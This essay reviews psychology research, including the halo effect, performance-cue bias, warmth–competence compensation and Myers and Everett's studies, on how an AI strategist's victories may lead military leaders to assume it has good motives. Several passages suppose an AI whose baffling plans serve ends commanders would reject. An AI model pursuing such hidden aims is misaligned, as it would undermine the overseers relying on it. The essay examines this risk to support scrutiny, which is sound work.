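Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, used two filmed interviews of the same man, a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a pronounced accent. He was enthusiastic and respectful towards his students in one, and cold and rigid in the other, where he said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The researchers showed each of 118 University of Michigan students one of the interviews, then asked how much they would like him as a teacher and how they felt about his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

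On an eight-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students were evenly split on his accent after the warm interview and overwhelmingly negative about it after the cold one.

The instructor might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students. Those students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent films couldn't show whether he exaggerated his accent in the cold interview, so the accent result is less secure than the results for appearance and mannerisms.

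The students did not notice the influence. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. The researchers asked another 56 whether their opinions of his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version tended to say that these traits had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of the traits. In interviews afterwards, most students kept denying that their liking had affected their ratings, some of them heatedly. Asking a commander whether a system's victories have affected his view of its motives would therefore probably reveal little.

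In this experiment, the lecturer's warmth influenced students' ratings of other traits. For an AI strategist, the influence would have to run the other way, from skill to apparent goodwill. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect, in which a general impression fills in traits that people know little about, from a strong one, which changes their judgement of things they can see for themselves. The experiment tested the strong form, since the students could see the lecturer's face. But the weak form would be enough to make a leader assume that an AI strategist's aims are good, because the leader cannot see them.

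### Ratings after good and bad results

The performance-cue effect is the shift in people's ratings of conduct or character when they learn that a person or group succeeded or failed. The founding study is Staw (1974), *Attribution of the "causes" of performance*, a working paper published in a journal the following year. Staw had 60 undergraduates work in groups on a financial puzzle for half an hour. He then told randomly chosen groups that they had done quite well and the others that they had not done too well, regardless of their actual results.

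Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, recounts that group members who believed they had succeeded remembered their group as more cohesive, with better communication and more openness to change. Vanity can explain only part of this, because Staw found the same pattern among 60 students who had only read and heard about a group doing the task.

Staw criticized a common kind of survey. If employees of profitable firms report cohesive teams, cohesion may have produced the profits, or the employees may have inferred cohesion from the profits. A survey of officers about an AI strategist has the same weakness if they already know how often it has won.

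Moody (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias*, pooled 28 studies of this kind, with 43 independent samples and 4,013 participants. On average, people gave ratings 0.65 standard deviations higher after a good report than after a bad one (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after a good report is higher than about 74 percent of those after a bad one. The effect varied with what people rated and when they heard the result.

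| Condition | Effect sizes | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| General evaluations | 22 | 0.98 |
| Reports of specific behaviour | 36 | 0.52 |
| Rating a group | 19 | 0.86 |
| Rating a leader | 27 | 0.52 |
| Rating oneself | 4 | 0.59 |
| Result given before observation | 20 | 0.55 |
| Result given after observation | 21 | 0.77 |
| Result given during observation | 2 | 0.18 |

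General evaluations shifted almost twice as much as reports of specific behaviour. This is a problem for judgements of benevolence, which are usually general. An overall impression can influence the answer to "Does the system have our interests at heart?" far more than the answer to "Did the system report the weakness in its supply plan?"

Knowing the results can also bias answers to specific questions. Some studies in the meta-analysis counted false alarms, in which a rater reports behaviour that never took place. Knowledge of results shifted these by 0.50 standard deviations, about as much as it shifted reports of behaviour that did take place (0.48). An officer who knows that an operation succeeded might similarly remember a warning that the system never gave.

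Much of the effect seems to arise in memory or judgement, because raters who heard the results only after watching still showed an effect of 0.77. They would have shown none if results worked only by directing people's attention. A single famous victory could therefore improve a leader's opinion of how the system behaved over the previous two years. People who had done the task themselves showed about the same effect as observers, so taking part offers no clear protection. Training reduced the effect, though only six samples included any.

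Moody's average of 0.65 measures the gap between ratings after a good report and ratings after a bad one. Part of that gap may come from people marking down the failures, in which case a leader who has seen only successes would show a smaller shift. Every study took place in a laboratory with undergraduates, who had little at stake. They mostly rated leadership and teamwork, and Moody did not analyse ratings of honesty or goodwill separately.

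In accounts of real companies, the traits judged are closer to moral character. Rosenzweig's main example is the computer maker Dell, which ranked first in *Fortune*'s list of the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later its performance had slumped, its founder had removed the chief executive, and commentators accused it of complacency, hubris and reluctance to change. Rosenzweig replies that Dell's managers had known since the late 1990s that their dominance wouldn't last. They had moved into storage, printers and televisions, where Dell's fast manufacturing might help, and had kept looking for ways to cut costs. He suggests that if they had entered a completely different business and failed, the press would have called them arrogant.

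Opinions of Cisco, which makes networking equipment, changed in the same way. In the late 1990s observers praised its strategy, its handling of acquisitions and its attention to customers. When the technology bubble burst they criticized all three, though Rosenzweig argues that the company had changed little. He thinks results influence these judgments because qualities such as leadership and culture are hard to define, while profits are concrete.

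The engineering group ABB is the most relevant case, because opinion of its leader's ethics changed as well. In *Book Review*, which discusses Rosenzweig's book on the subject, Kay recalls that Percy Barnevik was for years the most admired business leader in Europe. After ABB stumbled, writers described his charisma as a cult of personality and his finely judged risks as rash gambles. Those who had thought him the most upright of corporate citizens now found his practices ethically questionable. Kay attributes all this to the change in results. But failure also invites scrutiny, so some of the change may reflect real misconduct that nobody looked for while profits were rising. In that case, the earlier praise was mistaken and went unchallenged because results were good.

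Collecting more opinions tends to cancel out random errors, but it does not remove a bias in one direction. Rosenzweig describes how Jim Collins and Jerry Porras used more than 100 books and 3,000 documents to explain the success of 18 companies in *Built to Last*. Much of this material came from people who already knew how well the companies had done. Over the five years after the study, more than half of the 18 failed to match the overall stock market. Some decline was to be expected after such a long run of success, but a decline this quick and widespread fits Rosenzweig's view that Collins and Porras had mostly found out how people describe successful companies.

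### Why ratings of skill and goodwill move together

Ratings of skill and goodwill could rise and fall together because a favourable impression of one spreads to the other, because people have theories about what produces success, or because the two qualities are actually correlated. An experiment can show that one judgement affects another without showing which explanation is right, and the explanations have different implications for an AI strategist.

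If a general impression affects how people rate other traits, it should affect even traits that have no bearing on success. The lecturer's looks, for example, had nothing to do with how he treated students. A leader pleased with a system's victories would then rate its loyalty more highly, and probably its screen layout too.

Implicit theories are more selective. People who believe that good results come from good teams can infer from a success that the members listened to one another, without feeling anything in particular about them. Moody cites an experiment in which results affected ratings even though the raters had observed no behaviour. In other studies, where raters had seen plenty of relevant behaviour, the effect was very small. This fits the idea that people use theories to fill gaps in what they know. Whether success makes software look benevolent would then depend on what people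 think makes software succeed. Many people believe that cooperation makes teams effective, but presumably fewer believe that a planning system wins because it cares about its user. They might still believe that conscientious developers build systems that are both effective and well behaved.

The qualities may also be correlated in reality. Kay points out that a hotel with friendly receptionists probably has clean bedrooms too, because managers who can inspire the front desk can often motivate the cleaners. Ratings can correlate even when neither judgement influences the other. In an example from Nisbett and Wilson, a football player likes hearty men and finds brawn handsome, while a drama student likes witty men and finds a lean, ascetic look handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likeability and looks will correlate.

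Real and illusory halos are hard to separate in ordinary ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research. Tallarigo, a US Air Force captain, warned in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations* that the patterns psychologists call rater errors do not always show that ratings are inaccurate. A commander may rate an AI strategist highly on everything because the system is excellent.

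Staw's experiment avoids this difficulty because he assigned the good and bad reports at random, so real differences between groups could not explain the ratings. But his students believed the reports. If successful groups really do tend to communicate better, it was reasonable to infer good communication from success, and the students were wrong only because the report was false. False alarms, in which raters said they had seen something that was not there, are harder to defend. An AI strategist's victories are usually real, but even an accurate record is no reason to rate the strategist as more benevolent if an adviser with bad intentions would have won just as often.

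### When skill makes a target seem cold

Stereotypes of social groups often show the reverse pattern. In 2002 the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed that people judge groups mainly on warmth, which concerns a group's intentions, and competence, which concerns whether it can carry them out. Warmth resembles benevolence, and competence resembles ability. Yzerbyt (2018), in *The Dimensional Compensation Model*, notes that many groups are rated high on one and low on the other. When Yzerbyt and two colleagues asked French people and French-speaking Belgians about both nations, each group rated the French as more competent and the Belgians as warmer.

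Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, tested how competence affects ratings of warmth for groups that people know nothing about. They invented a Blue group and a Green group, and gave participants 32 cards, each describing something that a member of one group had done. In one version, most of the cards about competence made one group look capable and the other incapable, while the evidence about warmth was equally mixed for both. After reading the cards, participants rated the competent group as colder than the other. The larger the difference they saw in competence, the colder they rated the more competent group by comparison. Psychologists call this the compensation effect.

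The trade-off between warmth and competence disappeared when Judd and colleagues had each participant read about and rate only one group. People who read about the competent group rated it slightly warmer than others rated the incompetent one, which is a weak halo effect. In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, an introduction to this research, attributes the difference to whether people are judging individuals, who receive halos, or groups, which receive trade-offs. Whether people are comparing two targets probably matters more, because the 2005 experiments found the trade-off with pairs of individuals as well as pairs of groups.

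In a later study, *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception*, Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt varied only the order in which people rated photographs of faces for intelligence and warmth. Some rated every face on one trait before starting on the other, while the rest rated each face on both traits before moving to the next. The researchers expected a halo (higher ratings on one trait going with higher ratings on the other) from the first order and compensation (higher ratings on one going with lower ratings on the other) from the second, and the relation between the faces' average ratings did change sign.

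Whether raters compare groups may also explain how compensation fits with Moody's results, in which the performance-cue effect was stronger for groups than for leaders. In the studies she pooled, each rater heard either a good report or a bad one, so nobody had to compare a successful group with a failed one. The evidence also differed, since Staw gave people a result, while Judd and colleagues gave them examples of competent behaviour.

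Compensation has other limits. In experiments that Yzerbyt describes, it appeared only when one group was clearly ahead and the two were not in conflict. When neither was ahead and they disagreed, people rated their own group higher on both warmth and competence. *Compensation is for real* also found compensation when the gap was large, along with a sense that the difference in status was legitimate. The effect seems confined to warmth and competence, since *Direct and Indirect Dimensional Compensation* found that a halo returns when people rate a third quality, such as healthiness.

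Only experiments with AI can establish whether people judge software as they judge one another. If they do, their view of an AI strategist's intentions will depend on what they compare it with. A leader who uses a single system and looks back on its victories is like the participants who rated one group, and should think slightly better of its intentions. The same leader might find the system cold after comparing it with a human staff that plans less well. The trial at Nellis encouraged that comparison by scoring software against people. Officers who fear the system will take their jobs are in conflict with it, and may rate their colleagues higher on both ability and goodwill.

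The order of questions on an evaluation form could change which system seems most benevolent, even when the evidence is the same. The study of faces suggests that if officers rate several systems for skill before rating any of them for goodwill, the most skilled system will also seem the most benevolent. That same system may seem the least benevolent if officers rate each system on both traits before moving to the next.

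Compensation is a poor safeguard against misplaced trust. A leader who thinks a system is cold because it is clever has learned no more about its aims than one who thinks it is kind for the same reason, and may wrongly reject good advice. Seeming cold can also make a target seem more competent. In *You want to appear competent?*, Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009) gave 79 students cards that showed one group as competent and the other as incompetent. On a scale from −4 to 4, the competent group scored 2.89 for competence when the cards also made it look colder than the other group, and 1.99 when they made it look warmer. An AI strategist that writes bluntly about acceptable losses might likewise seem more skilled than its plans warrant when compared with a rival that seems kind but inept.

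Warmth is also broader than benevolence. The 2005 experiments measured it with the words sociable, caring, insensitive and unfriendly, and only "caring" comes close to describing someone who wants good for others. Later work separates sociability from moral qualities such as trustworthiness and benevolence. Officers may therefore call an AI strategist cold because of its manner but still assume, after enough victories, that it is on their side.

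## Whether people infer good motives from machine intelligence

Experiments on lecturers, student teams and invented groups can't settle how people judge software, because software, unlike a person, may have been programmed to behave well. *Responsible (use of) AI* noted that it was unclear whether people would attribute an AI's behaviour to benevolent intentions or simply to its programming. Someone who credits only the programming could admire an AI strategist's victories without thinking any better of its motives.

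Myers and Everett have since run nine studies on whether people infer morality from machine intelligence, with 3,895 participants, most of them British. They preregistered all nine, recording their planned analyses in advance. Some participants read about a highly intelligent agent or an unintelligent one. Others rated an agent, read that a breakthrough had made it far more intelligent, and rated it again. The agent was usually an imaginary AI called OmegaAI. In the five main studies, some participants instead read about a man called Tom, who in the breakthrough versions took a pill that raised his intelligence.

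Across multiple studies, people expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was a man or a machine. In Study 1b, one group read that the agent had gone from very low to superhuman intelligence. Their ratings of its morality on a seven-point scale rose by about 0.2 points for Tom, the man, and about 1.1 for OmegaAI, the machine.

### Intelligence as the ability to reach any goal

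Results like these could come from loose wording. Some participants may think that intelligence includes wisdom, and others may call an AI moral merely because it knows the rules. Myers and Everett addressed both problems in their last three studies. They told participants to treat intelligence only as the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it had, so an AI could be highly intelligent while pursuing a terrible one. They also asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately. For competence, they asked whether the agent understood moral norms, could predict the good and bad results of its actions, and could explain why an action was right or wrong. For motivation, they asked how concerned it was to avoid harm, how motivated it was to help others, and how fair it was.

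Myers and Everett link moral motivation to benevolence and integrity in the 1995 model of trust, so the second set of questions comes close to what a leader needs to know about an AI strategist.

In Study 2b, 362 people rated an agent, either Tom or OmegaAI, before and after its intelligence rose. Ratings of moral competence went up by about 2.4 points for both. That increase is reasonable, because an agent that gets better at reaching its goals probably also gets better at predicting what its actions will do. But ratings of moral motivation also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI, although nothing in the text had changed what either of them wanted.

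Study 3 tested this more directly. Its 365 participants read about the same kind of breakthrough and used a slider to rate how much they thought it had reduced or increased each quality in the agent.

| Rating after the rise in intelligence | Study 2b, AI | Study 2b, human | Study 3, AI | Study 3, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
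| Danger | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The numbers are effect sizes (Cohen's d), calculated here as the average change divided by the standard deviation of participants' individual changes, so they aren't directly comparable with Moody's averages. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.07 would mean that about 86 percent of participants thought better of the AI's motives after the breakthrough, and an effect of 0.56 would mean that about 71 percent thought better of Tom's.

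Trust in the AI rose sharply in Study 2b, while the small increase for Tom (0.12) could easily be due to chance. People seem to know that intelligence can make a dishonest person more effective, but to apply this less readily to software. The difference in moral motivation is less certain, because people in Study 3 expected about the same improvement in both agents. One possible reason is that people generally gave the AI lower initial moral ratings, which left more room for an increase when they rated it twice.

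Participants in Study 3 expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Both expectations make sense if trust depends partly on what an agent wants and danger partly on what it can do. Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also tended to expect a larger rise in trustworthiness and a smaller rise in danger. Myers and Everett suggest that greater intelligence makes an AI seem more dangerous by increasing what it can do, and less dangerous by making its motives seem better. A leader might be alarmed by an AI strategist's growing power, then reassured by assuming without evidence that its motives are good. However, the links between moral motivation, trustworthiness and danger are correlations between answers to the same survey, and the results on danger varied across the nine studies. In Study 2b the AI seemed slightly less dangerous after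 the breakthrough, and in some other studies intelligence made no difference to how dangerous it seemed.

### A halo, or a theory about clever machines

The halo effect would be the simplest explanation, but Myers and Everett think it can't be the whole explanation, because in Study 1b raising morality increased ratings of intelligence more than raising intelligence increased ratings of morality. They also note that the effects differed between Tom and the AI, and that intelligence influenced ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation.

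A halo effect could still explain the unequal effects, because an impression need not spread equally to every trait or target. It is harder to explain why people in Study 3 expected the AI to be more dangerous as well as more trustworthy. If the AI had simply made a better impression, it should have seemed safer.

Another difference from the classic halo experiment is that participants in Study 3 said openly that a rise in intelligence would improve an agent's motives, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that their liking for a lecturer had affected their other ratings. This suggests that many participants in Study 3 hold something like a theory linking intelligence to motives. Their error should be easier to correct, since people can examine a belief that they know they hold.

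The origin of such a theory is less clear. People may believe that intelligence and morality go together in humans and extend this belief to machines. They may also assume that responsible developers attend to an AI's ethics as they improve its abilities. Myers and Everett consider this second explanation less likely, because the breakthrough they described affected only intelligence and because people drew the same inference about Tom. Still, a participant could easily imagine that a laboratory capable of such an advance would be careful with it.

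Machines may also seem to lack the usual reasons for behaving badly. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) proposes that people suspect an AI of fewer ulterior motives because it has no desire for wealth, status or power. Myers and Everett similarly suggest that people find it less natural to imagine a cruel AI than a cruel man. People may therefore attribute an AI's low morality to ignorance of right and wrong, and expect more intelligence to correct it. A leader who reasons this way about an AI strategist would miss the danger that it could recommend a disastrous plan without being greedy or cruel.

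The wording of the studies may have added to the effect. Participants had to judge how moral the agent was while knowing almost nothing about it except how intelligent it was. In the breakthrough versions, the agent also began with very low intelligence. An AI that can't recognise harm can hardly be concerned to avoid it, so part of the rise in perceived moral motivation may reflect a change from having no real motives to having some. The fairness question also covered being unbiased and impartial, which partly depends on skill. These points might account for some of the increase, though probably not for the belief that a more capable AI is also more motivated to help others.

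Even if the most capable models currently behave best, the participants went further by inferring that such models have good motives. Myers and Everett point out that training on human ratings makes a system behave as people prefer but does not give it concern for their welfare.

### Whether people keep skill and goodwill apart

People may infer some goodwill from intelligence and still see the two as different. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* with 270 American Reddit users. Participants saw an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some, the assistant only summarised the post, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked the facts. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. Everyone then rated the assistant's intelligence, how humanlike it seemed, and its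 ability, integrity and benevolence.

Participants who thought the assistant intelligent also tended to rate it higher on all three parts of trustworthiness: ability, integrity and benevolence. With the assistant's humanlike qualities held constant, the standardized association with perceived intelligence ranged from strong for ability (.651) to moderate for benevolence (.364), with integrity in between (.493). The differences between these associations were statistically reliable.

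The figure for benevolence leaves out an indirect association. Intelligent assistants also seemed more like people (.393), and those that seemed more like people also seemed more benevolent (.335). If these judgements occur in the order specified in the model, multiplying the two figures adds about .13, for a total association between intelligence and benevolence of about .50. The same calculation barely changes the figure for ability, because seeming like a person had almost no separate association with ability.

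Participants gave all these ratings in one survey, so the associations don't show that perceived intelligence caused the other ratings. Only the random assignment of functions and explanations could show causes. People who saw three functions noticed that the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent. The estimated effect was .128, which was no longer significant after Mao and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. The extra functions also did not reliably affect ratings of its ability, integrity or benevolence, and the explanation made almost no difference to perceived intelligence.

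The experiment didn't make the assistant seem more intelligent, so it can't show whether doing so would also make it seem kinder. It does suggest that impressive features are less persuasive than one might fear. If a vendor adds a logistics module and a wargaming module to an AI strategist, officers may believe that it can do more without believing that it is cleverer, let alone that it is on their side.

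Mao and colleagues could also separate ability, integrity and benevolence statistically, so participants did not treat them as one quality. Another recent questionnaire seems to show the opposite. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 people in Britain about the language model they used most. Participants rated it from 0 to 10 on each of the eight items in the PT-LLM-8 scale, which cover accuracy, data security, fairness, avoidance of harmful content, good performance across topics, clear explanations, response to feedback and compliance with the law.

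Answers to the eight items formed a single factor, so one underlying opinion could account for much of the pattern. The largest component explained about 64 percent of the variance. Belief that the model was accurate correlated .66 with belief that it would keep personal data secure, although data security depends largely on how the company behaves rather than on how good the model is. People who are impressed by the model's answers apparently tend to trust the company with their data as well.

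This is only indirect evidence about benevolence, because Yankouskaya and colleagues took their items from a technical framework for evaluating language models rather than from the 1995 model of trust. Their scale was also unlikely to reveal separate factors, because it had only one question for each quality, and factors usually show up only when several questions concern the same thing. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, asked at least three questions about each part of trustworthiness. Every PT-LLM-8 item also began with "I trust my primary LLM will", which may have encouraged similar answers. By some measures, a single factor was also a weak fit for the data.

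Users did make distinctions. On average, they rated their model 7.9 for performing well across topics but only 5.9 for handling their data securely, a difference that a single trust score would hide. Such ratings can still be correlated across people even when one is much lower on average.

### When an adviser makes a mistake

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 participants each play a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some versions worked with an AI. In half of the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser at first failed to notice. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, the adviser found it by asking the AI to check, or an AI monitoring the conversation pointed it out. The student always ended up with a valid schedule.

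Making a mistake lowered an adviser's ratings for expertise and, to a lesser extent, for integrity and benevolence. The mistake accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in ratings of expertise, 6 percent for integrity and 4 percent for benevolence. In the version without AI, the average expertise rating was 6.38 out of 7 when the adviser made no mistake and 5.37 when they did. The average benevolence ratings were 5.77 and 5.37, respectively.

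Some of that may be reasonable. The benevolence questions were about whether the adviser was moral, ethical, responsible and considerate, and an adviser who overlooks an invalid course may really have been less careful with the student. The integrity questions included honesty and sincerity, and it is harder to see why the mistake would suggest that someone lacks either. The experiment also compared advisers who made a mistake with advisers who didn't, so it can't show whether a long run of successes would raise ratings of character above their starting level.

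Trust in the AI, however, did not rise when it caught the adviser's mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human adviser responsible and may have seen the AI's contribution as part of the procedure, especially since it did not show how confident it was. If officers think the same way, an AI strategist that quietly corrects a staff plan may get little credit, while the staff officer loses some. But participants rated the AI only on general questions about trust, so the study does not show whether they thought it more benevolent. They also saw it correct only one schedule.

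### Low ratings that rise with competence

Research on software that does the work of a manager provides some of the best evidence against the idea that people see machines as benevolent. In *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management*, Li and Bitterly found that people consider such software less benevolent than human managers and trust it less as a result. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for perceived ability and integrity. A summary of the published article, *How perceived lack of benevolence harms trust of artificial intelligence management*, describes a survey of 400 delivery riders in mainland China and three experiments with 2,350 participants. People preferred human managers when the job required a lot of empathy.

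One of the experiments varied how the workplace treated its employees. In a supportive workplace, people rated a human manager's benevolence at 5.38 out of 7 and an algorithmic manager's at 3.84. In an abusive one, both received about 2. People therefore gave the algorithmic manager some credit for good treatment, but its rating was only 1.8 points higher in the supportive workplace, about half the difference for the human manager.

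These findings are compatible with those of Myers and Everett because the comparisons differ. Li and Bitterly compared software with people, whereas Myers and Everett mainly compared more intelligent software with less intelligent software. A machine can start well below a human in perceived goodwill, gain a good deal as it becomes more competent, and still end up lower. The supplement to the nine studies shows this pattern. In three pilot studies, Myers and Everett asked how moral an AI was compared with a human, on a scale from −3 (much less moral) through 0 (equally moral) to 3 (much more moral).

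| What participants read about | Less intelligent AI | More intelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' forecasts of AI in general | −1.65 | −1.16 |
| An AI's success or failure at designing a vaccine | −1.60 | −0.76 |
| The same AI before and after a breakthrough | −1.00 | −0.77 |

Every figure is negative, which means that on average people always judged the AI less moral than a human. The gap was always smaller when the AI was more intelligent. In the vaccine study, people placed the successful AI about half as far below the human standard as the unsuccessful one.

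Trust in an AI can rise faster than ratings of its morality, so an initial suspicion of machines may not stop leaders from trusting an AI strategist too much. In the vaccine study, the successful AI scored 3.65 out of 7 for morality, below the scale's midpoint, and 4.63 for trustworthiness, above it. The unsuccessful AI scored 2.72 for morality and 3.10 for trustworthiness. In Study 2a, which used the narrow definition of intelligence, participants trusted a highly intelligent AI about as much as a human being. A leader may therefore trust a system as much as a member of staff while still saying that it has no feelings for anyone.

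### The effect of a warm manner

Many AI systems converse in ordinary language, so their tone may also affect judgements of their motives. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people talk to chatbots about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two interactions.

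Competence affected trust much more than warmth did. Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by about 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human by 1.3 points, but competence had no reliable effect on how human it seemed.

The chatbot's competence also affected how warm it seemed. Across the same warmth levels, chatbots of medium and maximal competence seemed about 1.1 and 0.9 points warmer, respectively, than one of minimal competence. Warmth had a smaller effect on perceived competence, about 0.4 points. The effect of competence on perceived warmth is the closest result to the performance-cue effect with working software, because participants judged the chatbot from its answers rather than a description.

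It may not be purely an error of judgement. The researchers set a language model's competence through its instructions, and a model told to be incompetent may also write curt or unhelpful answers. Its users would then be right to find it colder. The study also used "warmth" to mean friendliness, not benevolence.

Mao and colleagues found a closer link between humanlike qualities and perceived benevolence. Participants who thought the assistant seemed like a person also tended to think it had their interests in mind, even with perceived intelligence held constant, but they did not think it more able or more honest. The assistant looked equally humanlike in every version, so the differences came from how participants interpreted it. Together with the chatbot results, this suggests that people could trust a competent, friendly system for its skill and also attribute some goodwill to it because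 of its tone.

Kadambi and colleagues varied two kinds of empathy for the other half of the participants. A chatbot that showed it understood the user's point of view gained about 0.5 points of trust, while one that seemed to share the user's feelings gained none. Officers may well be more open to the first kind. A system that accurately restates a commander's intent and anticipates objections is doing part of its job, but it may also seem to care about what the commander wants.

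A system's expressions of goodwill may also become more persuasive as it gains authority. *Responsible (use of) AI* cites research by Lyons and colleagues in which describing a robot's intentions as benevolent helped most when the robot had the greatest freedom to act on them. It gives the example of a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help but passes by because it is following a fixed route. People would be unlikely to believe that such a robot cared. Similarly, an AI strategist's assurances about protecting troops might sound empty while it can only suggest plans, and more convincing once a leader has allowed it to start some of them. Its assurances would then be most persuasive when misjudging its aims could do the most harm.

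### Described intelligence and a real record

Most participants in Myers and Everett's studies only read that an AI was intelligent, and in some studies they had to assume this was entirely correct. A leader has to infer an AI strategist's ability from its results, which may be ambiguous, and this extra step could weaken the effect. But seeing a system succeed could make a stronger impression than reading about it. Myers and Everett suggest experiments in which people watch an AI give advice or play games that involve trust.

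The vaccine study came closest to showing participants a track record, because they read about the AI's performance at a particular task. In the successful version, OmegaAI identified a promising vaccine in minutes, after scientists had worked on the problem for years. Participants rated it 0.63 standard deviations higher on morality than the unsuccessful version. Myers and Everett later used more general descriptions because participants might have taken the vaccine's benefit to humanity as a sign of good character. That possibility weakens the study as a test of intelligence alone, but makes it more like the leader's situation. An AI strategist's victories also benefit the state it advises, and a leader can easily take that benefit as proof that the system wanted it.

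The participants also had nothing to lose, whereas trust as Mayer and colleagues define it requires that they do. The samples were mostly British and American members of the public, along with students in the chatbot experiment. Officers might be more sceptical because they have seen equipment fail, or less sceptical because their profession rewards results. In the first two pilot studies, people who said they knew more about AI were no less inclined to infer morality from intelligence, but a single question about familiarity is a poor proxy for years of professional experience.

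Research on enhanced humans is another reason for caution about extending the results. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study in which people who had gained superhuman mental abilities through brain technology seemed less moral to others. They suggest that such enhancement offends people's sense of what is natural in a way that an intelligent machine does not. How an agent became intelligent can apparently reverse the inference, and a military system whose abilities come from secret data or a foreign supplier might also arouse suspicion.

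These experiments differ most from the leader's situation in how long people used the AI. Participants in the chatbot study had 18 short interactions, and those in the course-planning study saw one schedule. A commander who has worked with an AI strategist for two years has seen some of its plans fail, and may remember whether it warned of the weakness beforehand.

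## Whether trust in proven commanders carries over to AI

A commander who has used an AI strategist for two years may answer doubts about its motives by pointing to how officers come to trust one another. Soldiers often carry out a plan they think unwise because the person who made it has won before. Hill and Blair (2025), of the US Army War College and US Army Cyber Command, apply this reasoning to AI in *Alien Oracles*. They write that the military has long understood that "trust is earned through results".

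Hill and Blair's example comes from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant planned to take Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, by marching his army into enemy territory without a protected supply line and attacking the city from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, one of his corps commanders, thought the plan reckless. But he knew and trusted Grant and did his part, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI to propose plans that look as strange to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman.

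### The argument from results

Hill and Blair argue that advanced AI will judge some complex military problems far better than people can, because it finds patterns in huge amounts of data and can learn by playing against itself. The more original its plans are, the harder commanders will find them to understand. Explanations won't help much, since a system can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the plan, and commanders in wartime have no time to check. Commanders must either act on plans they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who acts on such plans. Hill and Blair conclude that trust should rest on experience and rigorous calibration, in which several independently built AIs check one another's answers.

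These premises all concern the system's skill or how well people can follow its reasoning, not its aims. One of Hill and Blair's examples is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Human masters first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. The rules of Go define winning, so a baffling move that wins raises no question about the program's aims. A war plan may be baffling because it is brilliant or because it serves an end the commander would reject, and a commander who can't follow the reasoning can't tell which. If the best plans really are the hardest to understand, a system's aims will be hardest to check when its plans are best.

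### Sherman before and after Vicksburg

Sherman followed the plan before seeing any results. The day before his corps set out, he wrote to his brother that he had "less confidence than in any similar undertaking of the war", but that it was his duty to cooperate with zeal. Civil War Notebook (2012), a blog of documents from the period, reproduces the letter. A leader deciding how much authority to give an AI strategist has no such duty to it and can refuse.

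Grant's plan was also less opaque than the comparison suggests. In *Memoirs of General U. S. Grant, Part 3*, Grant recalls that Sherman told him privately that he was walking into a position an enemy would gladly spend a year manoeuvring him into. Sherman wanted to go back to Memphis and advance from a secure base. Grant replied that voluntary enlistment had mostly stopped, the last election had gone against the war, and a retreat to Memphis would discourage the public so much that no men or supplies would follow. Sherman understood this reasoning but still disagreed.

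The results did change Sherman's opinion of the plan. On May 18, 1863, looking down from the hills above Vicksburg, he told Grant that he had not felt sure of success until that minute. On May 29 he wrote to Senator John Sherman that the move had seemed too risky and that Grant deserved all the credit. Emerging Civil War's *Sherman's "Demon Spirit"* (2021) likewise describes the army's successes as convincing him.

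Sherman's trust in Grant's character seems to have had other sources. In a letter of March 10, 1864, which Civil War Notebook (2014) reproduces from the official records, he told Grant that "if I got in a tight place you would come if alive". His only doubts had been about Grant's knowledge of grand strategy and of books. Leaders with a successful AI strategist are in nearly the opposite position, since they are confident of its skill but have little reason to think it would come to their aid.

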